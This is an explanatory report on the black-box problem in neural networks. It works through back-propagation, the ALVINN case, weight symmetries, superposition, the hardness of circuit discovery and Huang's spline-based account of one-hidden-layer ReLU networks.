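# The black-box problem in neural networks: what back-propagation learns and how training could be controlled

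## What a neural network is, and the two questions the black box poses

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A programmer chooses the form of the function, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the outputs match examples, such as labeled photographs, or camera pictures of a road paired with the steering direction a human driver chose. Researchers built the first such networks in the early 1950s (Scientific American, *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*). The black-box problem is that a person can know every number in a trained network and still not understand how the network turns an input into an output. The problem is worse in large networks, but it already arises in networks with a few thousand numbers, and a network with three is enough to show part of the cause.

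### Units, layers and weights

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one more number (the bias), and passes the total z through an activation function. The activation function that matters most here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as σ(z) = max(0, z). When z is positive, ReLU returns z and the unit is called active. Otherwise it returns 0, and the unit is inactive and contributes nothing to the output.

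The medical imaging paper *Characterization of local linearity in deep learning CT denoising networks* calls ReLU the most commonly used activation function in neural networks. Huang (2025), in *Understanding Two-Layer Neural Networks with Smooth Activation Functions*, dates its popularity from 2010. Before then, the usual choice was a smooth curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises gradually from 0 to 1. A network needs an activation function because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. Without one, the network could represent only straight lines and flat planes, however many units it had.

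Several units side by side, all with the same inputs, form a layer. A one-hidden-layer network adds up the outputs of one such layer, each multiplied by its own output weight v:

f(x) = v₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂σ(w₂·x + b₂) + … + vₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

The layer is "hidden" because its values are neither the input nor the final output. Some papers also count the final sum as a layer and call the same network a two-layer network. A deep network feeds the outputs of one hidden layer into another, sometimes through dozens of layers. People often use "the weights" to mean all the adjustable numbers, including the biases.

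### One training step by hand

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, called the loss. A common choice for a single example is half the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. For each weight, it takes the gradient, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises, and moves the weight slightly in the opposite direction. A fixed number, the learning rate, scales the size of each step.

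The smallest possible case has one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = v·σ(wx + b). It starts from w = 1, b = 0 and v = 1, with a learning rate of 0.1. The only example is the input x = 2 with the right answer y = 1. The unit's total is 1·2 + 0 = 2, so the unit is active and the network outputs 2. This is too high by 1, so the loss is ½·1² = 0.5.

With half the squared error as the loss, a small rise in the output raises the loss at a rate equal to the error, here 1. The gradient for each weight is this rate times the rate at which the weight moves the output. Raising v moves the output at a rate of σ(2) = 2, so its gradient is 1·2 = 2. Raising w moves the unit's total at a rate of x = 2, which is multiplied by v = 1 to get the effect on the output, so its gradient is 1·1·2 = 2. Raising b moves the total at a rate of 1, so its gradient is 1·1·1 = 1.

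Each of these gradients is a product of the rates of change along the path from a weight to the loss. Back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams published in 1986, computes these products efficiently by working back from the error at the output towards the input and reusing the factors that several weights share. In the example, w and b share the factor "error times v". *A Deep-Network Piecewise Linear Approximation Formula* describes the algorithm as essentially the chain rule of calculus. Back-propagation supplies the gradients that gradient descent uses, although many writers, including Huang, use "back-propagation" for the whole procedure.

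Subtracting a tenth of each gradient from its weight gives the new weights. Repeating the calculation with these weights brings the output even closer.

| | Start | First gradient | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.77 |
| w | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.768 |
| b | 0 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.116 |
| Output at x = 2 | 2 | | 1.2 | 1.093 |
| Loss | 0.5 | | 0.02 | 0.004 |

If the steps continue, the weights settle near v = 0.743, w = 0.738 and b = −0.131, where the output is 1 and the gradients are zero. The final weights, together with the function they compute, are the training solution.

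Nothing about the example singles out those three numbers. As long as the unit is active, the network fits the point exactly whenever v(2w + b) = 1. That is one equation for three unknowns, so the fitting settings form a whole surface. A few of them:

| v | w | b | Function | Output at x = 2 | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | max(0, x/2) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | max(0, x/2) | 1 | 2 |
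| 1 | 1 | −1 | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | max(0, 3 − x) | 1 | 0 |

The top two rows have different weights but compute the same function. The others agree at the training point but disagree at x = 4, which the example gives no information about; the solution that training reached gives roughly 2.1 there. If training had started from any row of the table, the weights would not have changed, because the loss is already zero. Training can also get stuck without fitting the example. With starting values w = −1, b = 0 and v = 1, the unit's total at x = 2 is −2, so the unit is inactive, all the gradients are zero, and the loss stays at 0.5 however long training runs.

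### A black box with every weight in view

In this report, a black box is a neural network that produces its outputs in a way nobody understands, even though anyone who has the file can read all its weights. This differs from the everyday meaning of a sealed device.

Dean Pomerleau ran into this as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. His system ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a vehicle along a road. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described a version that used a "single hidden layer back-propagation network". It took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output a direction of travel, and he trained it on simulated images of roads. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau (1991) reported that the network could learn on the road in under five minutes from a human driver's example, and that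 it then drove a modified Chevy van on paved and unpaved roads at up to 20 miles per hour.

The network was small enough that all its weights would fit on a few sheets of paper. *ALVINN*, Waibel's lecture on Pomerleau's 1992 doctoral thesis, lists 960 inputs, arranged in a 30-by-32 grid, and 3,994 weights. Four hidden units, each with 960 weights and a bias, account for 3,844 of these, and thirty outputs, each with four weights and a bias, account for the other 150.

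In 1991, according to Scientific American, Pomerleau was riding in a Humvee steered by the network when it came to a bridge and swerved. He grabbed the wheel in time. Back in the laboratory, he could not tell from the network's weights why it had swerved, so he showed it many different images and recorded how it responded. He found that the steering had come to depend on the grass along the roadside, which marks the direction of most roads, and the bridge had no grass.

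Two features of this case apply to the black-box problem in general. First, the fault stayed hidden as long as the test drives resembled the training drives, because steering by the grass and steering by the road gave much the same result on those drives, just as the rows of the table above agree at x = 2. Second, Pomerleau diagnosed the fault from the outside, by experimenting with the network's inputs. This worked for one fault that had already appeared, but it did not show that the network had no others.

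### Huang's two questions

In *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* (2024), Changcun Huang, a mathematician at the Shuitu Institute of Applied Mathematics in Chongqing, divides the black-box problem into two questions. The first is how a solution found by back-propagation works. The second is "how to control the training process through a deterministic way", meaning how to reach a desired solution by a procedure whose result is known in advance. He asks both questions about networks with one hidden layer because he thinks their mechanism may be the basis of larger networks.

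Huang links the two questions by arguing that training searches a space of possible solutions, and that nobody can steer the search without knowing what the space contains. In the three-weight network, for example, someone who knows that the fitting solutions are the active settings with v(2w + b) = 1 can choose the constant function and write down v = 1, w = 0, b = 1. Without that knowledge, they can only start the descent somewhere and see where it stops.

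The argument is sound for the kind of control Huang has in mind, where the result is certain beforehand, but it is too strong as a claim about control in general. A developer who discovers that a network uses grass to steer can add pictures of grassless roads to the training data without any theory of the solution space. The network will probably drive better, though the developer has no guarantee of this. Even a complete description of the solutions does not show how to make gradient descent end on a particular one, although it may let the developer compute the weights directly instead.

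Huang's wording shifts towards that shortcut. In 2024 the aim was to control the training process. In the 2025 paper on smooth activation functions, Huang says that solving the black-box problem includes being able to build by hand, deterministically, a solution that gradient descent originally found. These are separate achievements, since a hand-built network needs no training to control. A related inverse problem, which some researchers call patterning, is to find training data that will produce a mechanism chosen in advance.

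By Huang's own account, he has made progress on how solutions work, but the question of control remains open. The 2024 paper addresses only how solutions work, and its abstract reports that solutions for a single input "could be completely understood" and those for several inputs "to some extent". His later *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) extends the theory to several hidden layers and declares the black box revealed "in this sense", meaning that a few basic principles combine to yield the solutions training finds. It leaves the problem of constructing a solution by hand for a given function or data set to future research.

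These verdicts are Huang's own. All three papers are single-author preprints, which researchers can post without peer review. The public listing of the 2024 paper gives a submission date of 11 November 2024 and no journal reference, and neither a journal version nor a published reply from another researcher is easy to find. *ReLU Networks Are Universal Approximators via Piecewise Linear or Constant Functions* (Huang, 2020) did appear in a refereed journal, *Neural Computation*. The division into two questions is useful whether or not his answers hold up, but the answers need checking against independent results.

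### What an explanation would have to explain

"How does the solution work?" is still loose, because people who ask it may want quite different things.

People may want to know what function the network computes, meaning which output it gives for every possible input, including inputs far from the training data. For the three-weight network, a graph can show this. For ALVINN, they would need to know the steering output for every picture the camera could take, and Pomerleau's tests sampled only a small fraction of those pictures.

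They may instead want to know what each unit contributes, which the function alone does not determine. For example, two networks can compute the function |x|, which drops any minus sign, on inputs between −1 and 1. One computes it as σ(x) + σ(−x), with one unit for the right arm of the V and one for the left. The other computes it as σ(1 − x) − σ(1) + 2σ(x), where the first two terms give the line −x across the whole interval and the last term bends that line upward from zero on. The two networks agree on every input in the interval, but deleting the unit σ(x) makes the right half of the first graph flat and the right half of the second fall below zero. An engineer who wants to repair or remove part of a network needs to know what each unit contributes.

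Or they may want to know why training ended on this solution when others fit equally well. The weights alone don't explain this, because the result also depends on the examples, the starting weights and the size of the steps. ALVINN showed the influence of the examples early on. The abstract of the 1989 paper reports that the internal representation "differs dramatically" when the network trains under different conditions. Pomerleau saw promise in this because the system could tailor its processing to the road at hand. The reliance on grass looks like a worse outcome of the same flexibility.

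Huang's theory is mainly about the function and the units. The 2025 paper takes its standard of success from theoretical physics and sets two tests. The theory should explain how a given training solution is put together and what its parameters mean, and experiments should find the solutions the theory predicts. A theory could pass both tests and still be unable to predict, before a training run starts, which of the possible solutions that run will reach.

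## Why visible weights do not explain a trained network

Pomerleau had all of ALVINN's weights and still needed experiments to discover that the network relied on roadside grass. The number of weights was part of the problem, but other obstacles appear even in networks with two or four hidden units. Many sets of weights compute the same function, a unit need not correspond to anything a person has a word for, and contradictory explanations can pass the same tests. In larger networks, finding a short explanation can also take impossibly long.

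### Many weight settings for one function

A one-hidden-layer network sums the contributions of its hidden units, so swapping two units, along with all their weights, leaves the function unchanged. ALVINN's four hidden units can be ordered in 4! = 24 ways, and twenty units in 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Two training runs could therefore reach the same solution but produce weight files that look unrelated.

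The network f(x) = σ(x) − σ(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level. A copy that lists the two units in the opposite order computes the same function. But averaging the two networks' weights position by position makes both output weights (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 everywhere. Comparing networks weight by weight therefore makes sense only after matching their units.

ReLU units have a further freedom. For any c > 0, σ(cz) = cσ(z), so

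vσ(w·x + b) = (v/c)σ(cw·x + cb).

Multiplying a unit's input weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its output weight by c does not change the network's output for any input. This is why v = 1, w = 0.5 and v = 0.5, w = 1 gave the same function in the three-weight network. Each unit therefore has infinitely many equivalent settings. Huang uses this rescaling in *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer* to show that a network can represent a given piecewise linear function of one input in infinitely many ways.

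Rescaling also makes the size of a weight an unreliable guide to its importance. In *From Black-Box to White-Box*, Moon (2025) uses tools from control engineering to score the units of a trained network near a chosen input. The score combines how strongly a small change in the input moves a unit with how strongly that unit moves the output. For the ReLU network f(x) = σ(x) + σ(x) at a positive input, the two identical units each get half of the total score. Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises that unit's share to 99%. Moon's examples use other activation functions, for which this rescaling would change the function, so the calculation is only a reason for caution about applying the score to ReLU networks.

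This is the easiest of the obstacles to deal with. An analyst can rescale every unit so that its input weights have length 1, then sort the units by a fixed rule. Some duplicates remain, however. The two networks for |x| described earlier still differ after any scaling and sorting, because σ(z) − σ(−z) = z, so σ(−z) can replace σ(z) if other units add the missing z.

### Concepts that do not line up with units

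Early interpretability research asked what each unit detects, partly following the view in neuroscience that the single neuron is the brain's basic functional part. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations, describes how this approach ran into trouble because single units respond to several kinds of features, both in artificial networks and in brains. Attention heads, the larger components that language models use to pass information between words, also respond to several things, and some research suggests that a single representation can span multiple layers.

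One proposed reason is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern across several units. Two ReLU units are enough to show how this works. Let the inputs cat, car and tree be 1 when a picture contains the thing and 0 otherwise, and let the hidden units be

unit 1 = σ(cat + tree), unit 2 = σ(car + tree).

The next layer recovers the concepts cat as σ(unit 1 − unit 2), car as σ(unit 2 − unit 1) and tree as σ(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1).

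| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat output | Car output | Tree output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tree | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cat and tree | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The network handles three concepts with two hidden units as long as each picture contains only one concept. Unit 1 responds to both cats and trees, so its value alone doesn't distinguish them, and no single unit stands for trees. The concepts interfere when a picture contains both a cat and a car, and the network produces the output for a tree. If such pictures are rare in the training data, these errors add little to the loss, and representing the third concept still lowers the loss overall.

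An analyst can look for patterns of activity instead of individual units. Sparse dictionary learning searches for a collection of patterns, usually more than there are units, such that a few of them add up to the activity that each input produces. In the small network, the activity (1, 1) could be one pattern, "tree", or the sum of the patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the hidden activity alone isn't enough to tell which. Here the next layer's weights show that it is "tree", since they turn (1, 1) into "tree" whatever was in the picture. In a large network, though, the later layers are just as hard to read as the earlier ones. Sharkey and colleagues count the lack of solid theoretical foundations for decomposition methods among the field's open problems.

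### Rival explanations that pass the same tests

Researchers call a subset of a network's units, with the connections between them, a circuit if it seems to produce the network's answers. A common test is to delete everything else and check whether the circuit still gives the same answers. Two circuits can both pass this test even if they support contradictory explanations of how the network works.

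Take a network that should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1. It has four hidden units and computes the total

½σ(x − y) + ½σ(y − x) + ½σ(x + y) − σ(x + y − 1),

and its answer is yes when the total exceeds ¼. The table lists what the units, called A to D in the order of the formula, add to the total.

| x, y | A | B | C | D | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
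| 1, 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | no |

An analyst who keeps only units A and B gets the right answer in all four cases and concludes that the network checks whether its inputs differ. Another who keeps only C and D also gets every answer right, but concludes that the network counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two. Of the 16 subsets of the units, 6 give the right answer in all four cases. Deleting either pair from the full network changes no answer, so a test of which pair is necessary would identify neither.

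More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish the two explanations, because there are only four cases. Fractional inputs can distinguish them. At x = y = 0.5, the full network and the counting pair output yes, while the comparing pair outputs no. At x = 0.4, y = 0, the full network outputs yes, but each pair on its own outputs no. Neither pair therefore describes the network accurately beyond the four cases.

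For four units, both explanations are true, since the network contains both mechanisms and adds their results. The formula above describes this completely. The difficulty arises when we want an explanation much smaller than the network, as we do when the network is large. Either explanation is enough to predict the answers to the four cases, but disabling the behaviour requires knowing about both pairs, since removing only one leaves the behaviour unchanged.

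The choice of method can determine which explanation an analyst reaches. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between two methods. An analyst can take a network apart and then work out what each piece does, or start with a concept and look for pieces that match it. In the four-unit network, an analyst using the second method will find a counter or a comparison, depending on which they look for. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, note that current methods for finding circuits often give conflicting results, and often return circuits that do not reproduce the network's behaviour faithfully.

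### The cost of finding a small explanation

Checking all 16 subsets of four units takes a minute by hand. Twenty units have about a million subsets and 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so an analyst needs a way to search without trying them all. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether a fast method can exist for networks built from ordinary stacked layers. Their basic problem is to decide, given a network M, an input x and a whole number u, whether there is a circuit C of at most u units such that C(x) = M(x).

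They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a candidate circuit quickly by running it on x, but no known method always finds such a circuit in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. A method that did would also provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems, which computer scientists have sought for decades without success.

The proof expresses one of these old problems as a network. The problem is to decide, from a list of who knows whom, whether some group of k people all know each other. The network has one unit for each person and, in the next layer, one unit for each pair of people who know each other. A pair unit is active only if the units for both people are present. The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair units are active, which is the number of pairs in a group of k. For k = 3, the question becomes whether a circuit of eight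 units (the input unit, three person units, three pair units and the output unit) can keep the output at 1. Such a circuit exists exactly when three people all know each other. A fast method for finding small circuits would therefore also find such groups quickly.

If the circuit has to agree with the network on every possible input, rather than just one, the problem becomes complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be even harder. Even checking a candidate circuit is then difficult, because a network with 100 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰ input combinations.

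The gap between tested inputs and all possible inputs is large in practice too. *Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) examined a related question, how many blocks of an image are needed to recover a digit classifier's predictions. The classifier divides each image into 16 blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 distinct held-out images, but 15 were necessary over all 4¹⁶ combinations, about 4.3 billion. The classifier was a decision tree, a chain of simple questions, and its structure let Simas establish the result without checking every combination. Neural networks do not, in general, have a structure that allows such a shortcut.

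Keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty, since the network in the proof about acquaintances has only two hidden layers. With one hidden layer and a single yes-or-no output, the basic problem does become easy for a given input. An analyst ranks the hidden units by how strongly they favour the network's answer and keeps the top ones until they suffice. This supports Huang's plan to begin with one hidden layer. But Adolfi and colleagues prove that, even in networks with one hidden layer, it is still hard to find k components of an input that fix the network's answer whatever values the other components take. For ALVINN, this would mean finding a small set of input values that determines the steering by itself.

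These results concern the worst case, and trained networks could have structure that makes them easier to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They also show that the basic problem remains hard when approximate answers are allowed, under five definitions of "approximate". An analyst can, however, quickly find a circuit that works on a given input and identify one unit in it whose removal breaks it, though the circuit's other units may not be needed.

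One way to find such a circuit is to delete units one at a time until the answer changes. In the four-unit network, tested on its four cases, deleting in the order A, B, C stops at the counting pair, while the order C, D, A stops at the comparing pair. Deleting D first changes the answer immediately, which leaves the analyst with all four units as the explanation. The method is fast, but the arbitrary choice of order determines which explanation the analyst finds and whether it simplifies the network at all.

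### The claim that networks are not black boxes

Chen (2025), in *Unraveling the Black-box Magic*, asserts that neural networks are not black boxes. According to Chen, they handle new examples because training can move the peaks and troughs of their output function onto the data. The argument uses networks with the smooth S-shaped activation function S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and no biases. At a peak or trough, the slope of the output with respect to each of the m inputs is zero, which gives m equations for each training example. If the weights of the earlier layers stay fixed, these equations are linear in the weights of the last layer. With one example and more than m units in the last hidden layer, they therefore have infinitely many solutions. Chen proposes to choose a solution that puts a peak on examples of the right class and a trough on the others, and to use more weights as the number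 of examples grows.

The algebra shows that a network can have zero slope at a training example. It does not show that trained networks work this way, and Chen reports no experiments. A small network of the same type shows that they need not:

g(x) = S(4S(2x) − 4S(−2x)).

The network's output is about 0.05 at x = −1 and 0.95 at x = 1, and it rises steadily between and beyond those points. It separates all negative numbers from all positive ones, including those outside the training set, without any peak or trough. Keeping its first-layer weights and requiring zero slope at any training example would force the two output weights to be equal, and the network would then give the same output for every input. Chen's analysis also has gaps. A point of zero slope may be a saddle rather than a peak or trough, and the analysis does not cover ReLU.

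The claim addresses Huang's question about control, since Chen proposes computing weights from equations instead of using gradient descent. The answer is incomplete because the only way Chen offers to find the wanted solution among the infinitely many is to try them one by one. The claim does not answer Huang's question of how the solutions found by training work, because Chen examines no such solution.

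### Interpretability of large models

Language models contain the same kinds of layers as the networks that Adolfi and colleagues studied, so the hardness results also apply to searching language models for circuits of single units. Researchers still search for circuits, using approximate methods. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it. In January 2025, they judged that the field still had "considerable distance" to cover before making satisfactory progress on most of its goals. They wrote that in almost all cases, developers do not understand the mechanisms behind their systems' capabilities.

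Part of the reason is that networks solve problems in ways people would not think to look for. The review describes image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them, much as ALVINN relied on grass. An analyst who searches such a model for a concept of "fish" may well find something that matches on the test photographs, although it may detect fingers. Even with a small network built like a language model and trained on modular addition, researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it.

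Another approach is to train networks that are easier to take apart. In November 2025, Moon highlighted work on weight-sparse transformers, which are language models trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero. The researchers then pruned the models further to isolate a circuit for each task. On carefully designed tasks about computer code, the circuits were compact and many of their parts corresponded to natural concepts. The researchers also checked that performance survived when they deleted everything except the circuit and collapsed when they deleted the circuit itself. Moon considers these among the clearest circuit-level explanations so far.

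A concept has fewer places to spread in a network with few connections, and there are fewer candidate circuits to search. Passing both deletion tests is also stronger evidence than passing one, because each pair in the four-unit network above passes the first test but fails the second. But the method works only on models built for the purpose. Moon notes that the demonstrations cover fairly small models and narrow tasks, and that the method does not directly apply to the dense networks in practical use.

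## One input: the trained network as a line with bends

A network with one hidden layer and a single input avoids most of these obstacles because its whole function can be drawn as a graph. The graph is always a continuous line made of straight pieces. Huang considers this case "completely understood", and in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* he makes the broader claim that the principles of one-hidden-layer networks in general "have been unravelled". For one input, he is right about how the weights produce the line, apart from some details that are easy to repair. His theorem does not address why training arrives at those weights.

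### Where the line bends, and by how much

A single unit contributes vσ(wx + b) to the output. This contribution is zero on one side of x = −b/w and a straight slope on the other, so its graph bends once, at a point called the unit's knot. A unit with positive w is active to the right of its knot and is said to face right, while a unit with negative w faces left. The sum of several units' contributions can bend only at their knots.

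In the three-weight network trained by hand earlier, the final weights put the knot at 0.131/0.738, or about 0.18, and give the line a slope of 0.743 · 0.738, or about 0.55, to the right of the knot. Training started with the knot at 0 and a slope of 1, then moved the knot to the right and flattened the slope until the line passed through (2, 1).

From left to right, the slope of a right-facing unit's output changes from 0 to vw at its knot. The slope of a left-facing unit's output changes from vw to 0, a change of −vw. Since w is negative for a left-facing unit, both changes equal v|w|. Dereich and Kassing (2021) call this change the unit's kink in *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks*. Rescaling a unit leaves its kink unchanged. If the input weight is 1 or −1, the kink equals the output weight.

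The knot, the kink and the direction fully describe a unit's effect on the line and leave out its arbitrary scale. *Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks as Splines* (Sahs, Pyle and colleagues, 2022) proposed studying one-input networks in much the same terms. The 2020 preprint of the same title uses vw where Dereich and Kassing use v|w|, so for left-facing units its "delta-slope" has the opposite sign from the actual change of slope.

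### Building a chosen line

Huang borrows his construction from the theory of splines, which are functions made of polynomial pieces joined at knots. The construction uses only right-facing units, and the simplest version gives them all an input weight of 1. Suppose the target line on the interval from 0 to 1 starts at height 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 0.25, falls with slope −1 until x = 0.5, and then rises with slope 2. It passes through (0, 0), (0.25, 0.25), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1).

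The slope changes by −1 − 1 = −2 at the first knot and by 2 − (−1) = 3 at the second. The units that make these bends are −2σ(x − 0.25) and 3σ(x − 0.5). Each is inactive to the left of its knot, so adding it doesn't change the line there. Once the knots are fixed, each of these output weights has only one possible value.

The first piece, y = x, still needs units of its own. Two units with knots to the left of the interval can make it, because each is active on the whole interval and adds a straight line there. A straight line has a slope and a height, so two adjustable output weights are enough. With knots at −2 and −1, the output weights p and q must satisfy p(x + 2) + q(x + 1) = x. This gives p + q = 1 and 2p + q = 0, so p = −1 and q = 2. The whole network is

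f(x) = −σ(x + 2) + 2σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x − 0.25) + 3σ(x − 0.5).

| Unit | x = 0 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −σ(x + 2) | −2 | −2.25 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 2σ(x + 1) | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |
| −2σ(x − 0.25) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| 3σ(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Output | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

Huang calls a unit global if it is active on the whole interval and local if its knot lies inside the interval. A unit can also be inactive on the whole interval. In this network, the global units set the first piece and the local units make the knots. A line with ζ pieces has ζ − 1 knots, so the construction uses two global units and ζ − 1 local ones, for a total of ζ + 1, which is four here.

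A local unit bends the line at one point but affects it from there to the edge of the interval. Changing the output weight from −2 to −2.1 lowers the line everywhere to the right of 0.25, and by 0.075 at x = 1. For this reason, people who work with splines usually prefer building blocks that are zero except near their own knots. ReLU units are not confined in this way, so an error at x = 1 produces a gradient for every unit that is active there, including the one whose knot is at 0.25.

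### Turning a unit round

Random starting weights are as likely to be negative as positive. In a network with nine hidden units, the chance that all nine start out facing right is 1 in 512, so a trained network will rarely match the construction above. Huang extends it with the identity σ(z) = z + σ(−z), which turns a unit round. For the last unit of the example it gives

3σ(x − 0.5) = 3(x − 0.5) + 3σ(0.5 − x).

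The left-facing unit 3σ(0.5 − x) makes the same bend as before, a slope change of 3 at x = 0.5. The straight line 3x − 1.5 is left over, and the global units can take it on. They now have to make x + 3x − 1.5 = 4x − 1.5 instead of x. Solving p + q = 4 and 2p + q = −1.5 gives p = −5.5 and q = 9.5, and the same line on the interval becomes

f(x) = −5.5σ(x + 2) + 9.5σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x − 0.25) + 3σ(0.5 − x).

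Huang calls the first version one-sided, because all its local units face the same way, and the second two-sided. Reversing one local unit has made the global units' weights about five times as large without changing the line. At x = 1, the global units now contribute −16.5 and 19, which mostly cancel.

The unit at 0.5 also does a different job in the two networks, as deleting it shows.

| Network | x = 0 | x = 0.25 | x = 0.5 | x = 1 |
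|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either version, complete | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| One-sided, without 3σ(x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Two-sided, without 3σ(0.5 − x) | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |

The unit has the same knot and output weight in both networks, but deleting it changes the output on the right half of one and the left half of the other. In the two-sided version, the global units no longer determine the first piece alone, because the left-facing unit is active there too. The graph of the function doesn't show which way a unit faces.

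A knot can also have units facing both ways. If both knots of the example get a left-facing unit as well as a right-facing one, the left-facing units can make the first piece with no global unit at all. Their output weights p and q must satisfy p(0.25 − x) + q(0.5 − x) = x, so p = −2 and q = 1. The right-facing units supply whatever slope change is still missing, which is −2 − (−2) = 0 at 0.25 and 3 − 1 = 2 at 0.5. The right-facing unit at 0.25 drops out, and the network is

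f(x) = −2σ(0.25 − x) + σ(0.5 − x) + 2σ(x − 0.5).

Huang calls a two-sided form "substituted" when a left-facing unit replaces a right-facing one, "added" when a left-facing unit joins a right-facing one at the same knot, and "compound" when a network contains both arrangements.

These networks agree on the interval but not everywhere. At x = −2 the one-sided network outputs 0 and the network with one unit turned round outputs 7.5, because there the global units are inactive and cannot make up the difference. Agreement over all inputs is a much stricter demand. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, worked out every way in which two settings of the weights can give the same function on the whole input space. Apart from immediate changes such as reordering and rescaling, all of them come from the identity Huang uses to turn units round. For example,

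σ(x − 1) + σ(−x − 1) = σ(1 − x) + σ(x + 1) − 2

for every x. The two units on the left have opposite slopes, so turning both round leaves over only a constant, which a bias added to the output can supply. Such a coincidence is fragile. Ramakrishnan proves that an arbitrarily small change is enough to take any network to one that allows only reordering and rescaling. On a bounded interval no coincidence is necessary, because two global units with different knots can absorb any left-over line.

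### How many units a line needs

A line of ζ pieces never needs more than ζ + 1 units, and some lines need fewer. The network with no global units, for example, makes a line of three pieces with three units. Huang's claim that ζ + 1 is the minimum, because the first piece needs at least two units, therefore needs correcting. His completeness result, Corollary 3, does exclude the case where fewer than two units can make the first piece. The worked line is such a case even when all its units face right, since σ(x) alone makes its first piece and σ(x) − 2σ(x − 0.25) + 3σ(x − 0.5) is the whole line.

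This exception covers any first piece that would keep the same sign if extended across the whole interval, because a single global unit can make it. For instance, raising the worked line by 0.1 gives a first piece of x + 0.1, which is σ(x + 0.1) on the interval. The straight line 4x − 1.5, however, is negative at 0 and positive at 1. A single unit's contribution never changes sign, so this line needs two units, and ζ + 1 is the correct count for it.

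Huang's networks have no output bias. Dereich and Kassing prove that, with an output bias, a one-input line with n knots always needs either n or n + 1 units, which is ζ − 1 or ζ. By their theorem, if the first and last pieces of the worked line continue forever, the smallest networks that compute it have three units, and there are exactly four of them, not counting those that differ only in the order or scaling of their units. Solving for the weights gives the following list, where a 0 means that the network lacks that unit.

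| σ(0.25 − x) | σ(x − 0.25) | σ(0.5 − x) | σ(x − 0.5) | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 0.25 |
| −4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | −2 | −1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

In every row, the output weights at 0.25 add up to −2 and those at 0.5 add up to 3. Larger networks can divide each sum in more ways because they have more units.

### Huang's training runs

Huang compared his forms with three trained networks. Each had nine hidden units, and the training points came from a line with four pieces. He drew the starting weights and biases uniformly between −1 and 1 and ran plain back-propagation for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.002.

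The network he describes in most detail has knots at −1.5, 0 and 1.5. It has one global unit and six left-facing local units. (He gives the number as five but lists six.) Three of the six share one outer knot, two share the other, and the sixth has its knot at 0. The remaining two units face right, so both outer knots have units facing both ways. This is a compound form. Units with the same knot and direction differ only in scale and can be merged, leaving six effective units. Huang's construction needs five for a line of four pieces.

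In another run, two non-global units made the first piece, as in the three-unit network above. Huang classes this as an added form. In the remaining run, only five of the nine units were effective, which equals ζ + 1. Huang presents this as demonstrating the minimum, but one network with five effective units cannot show that four would have been too few.

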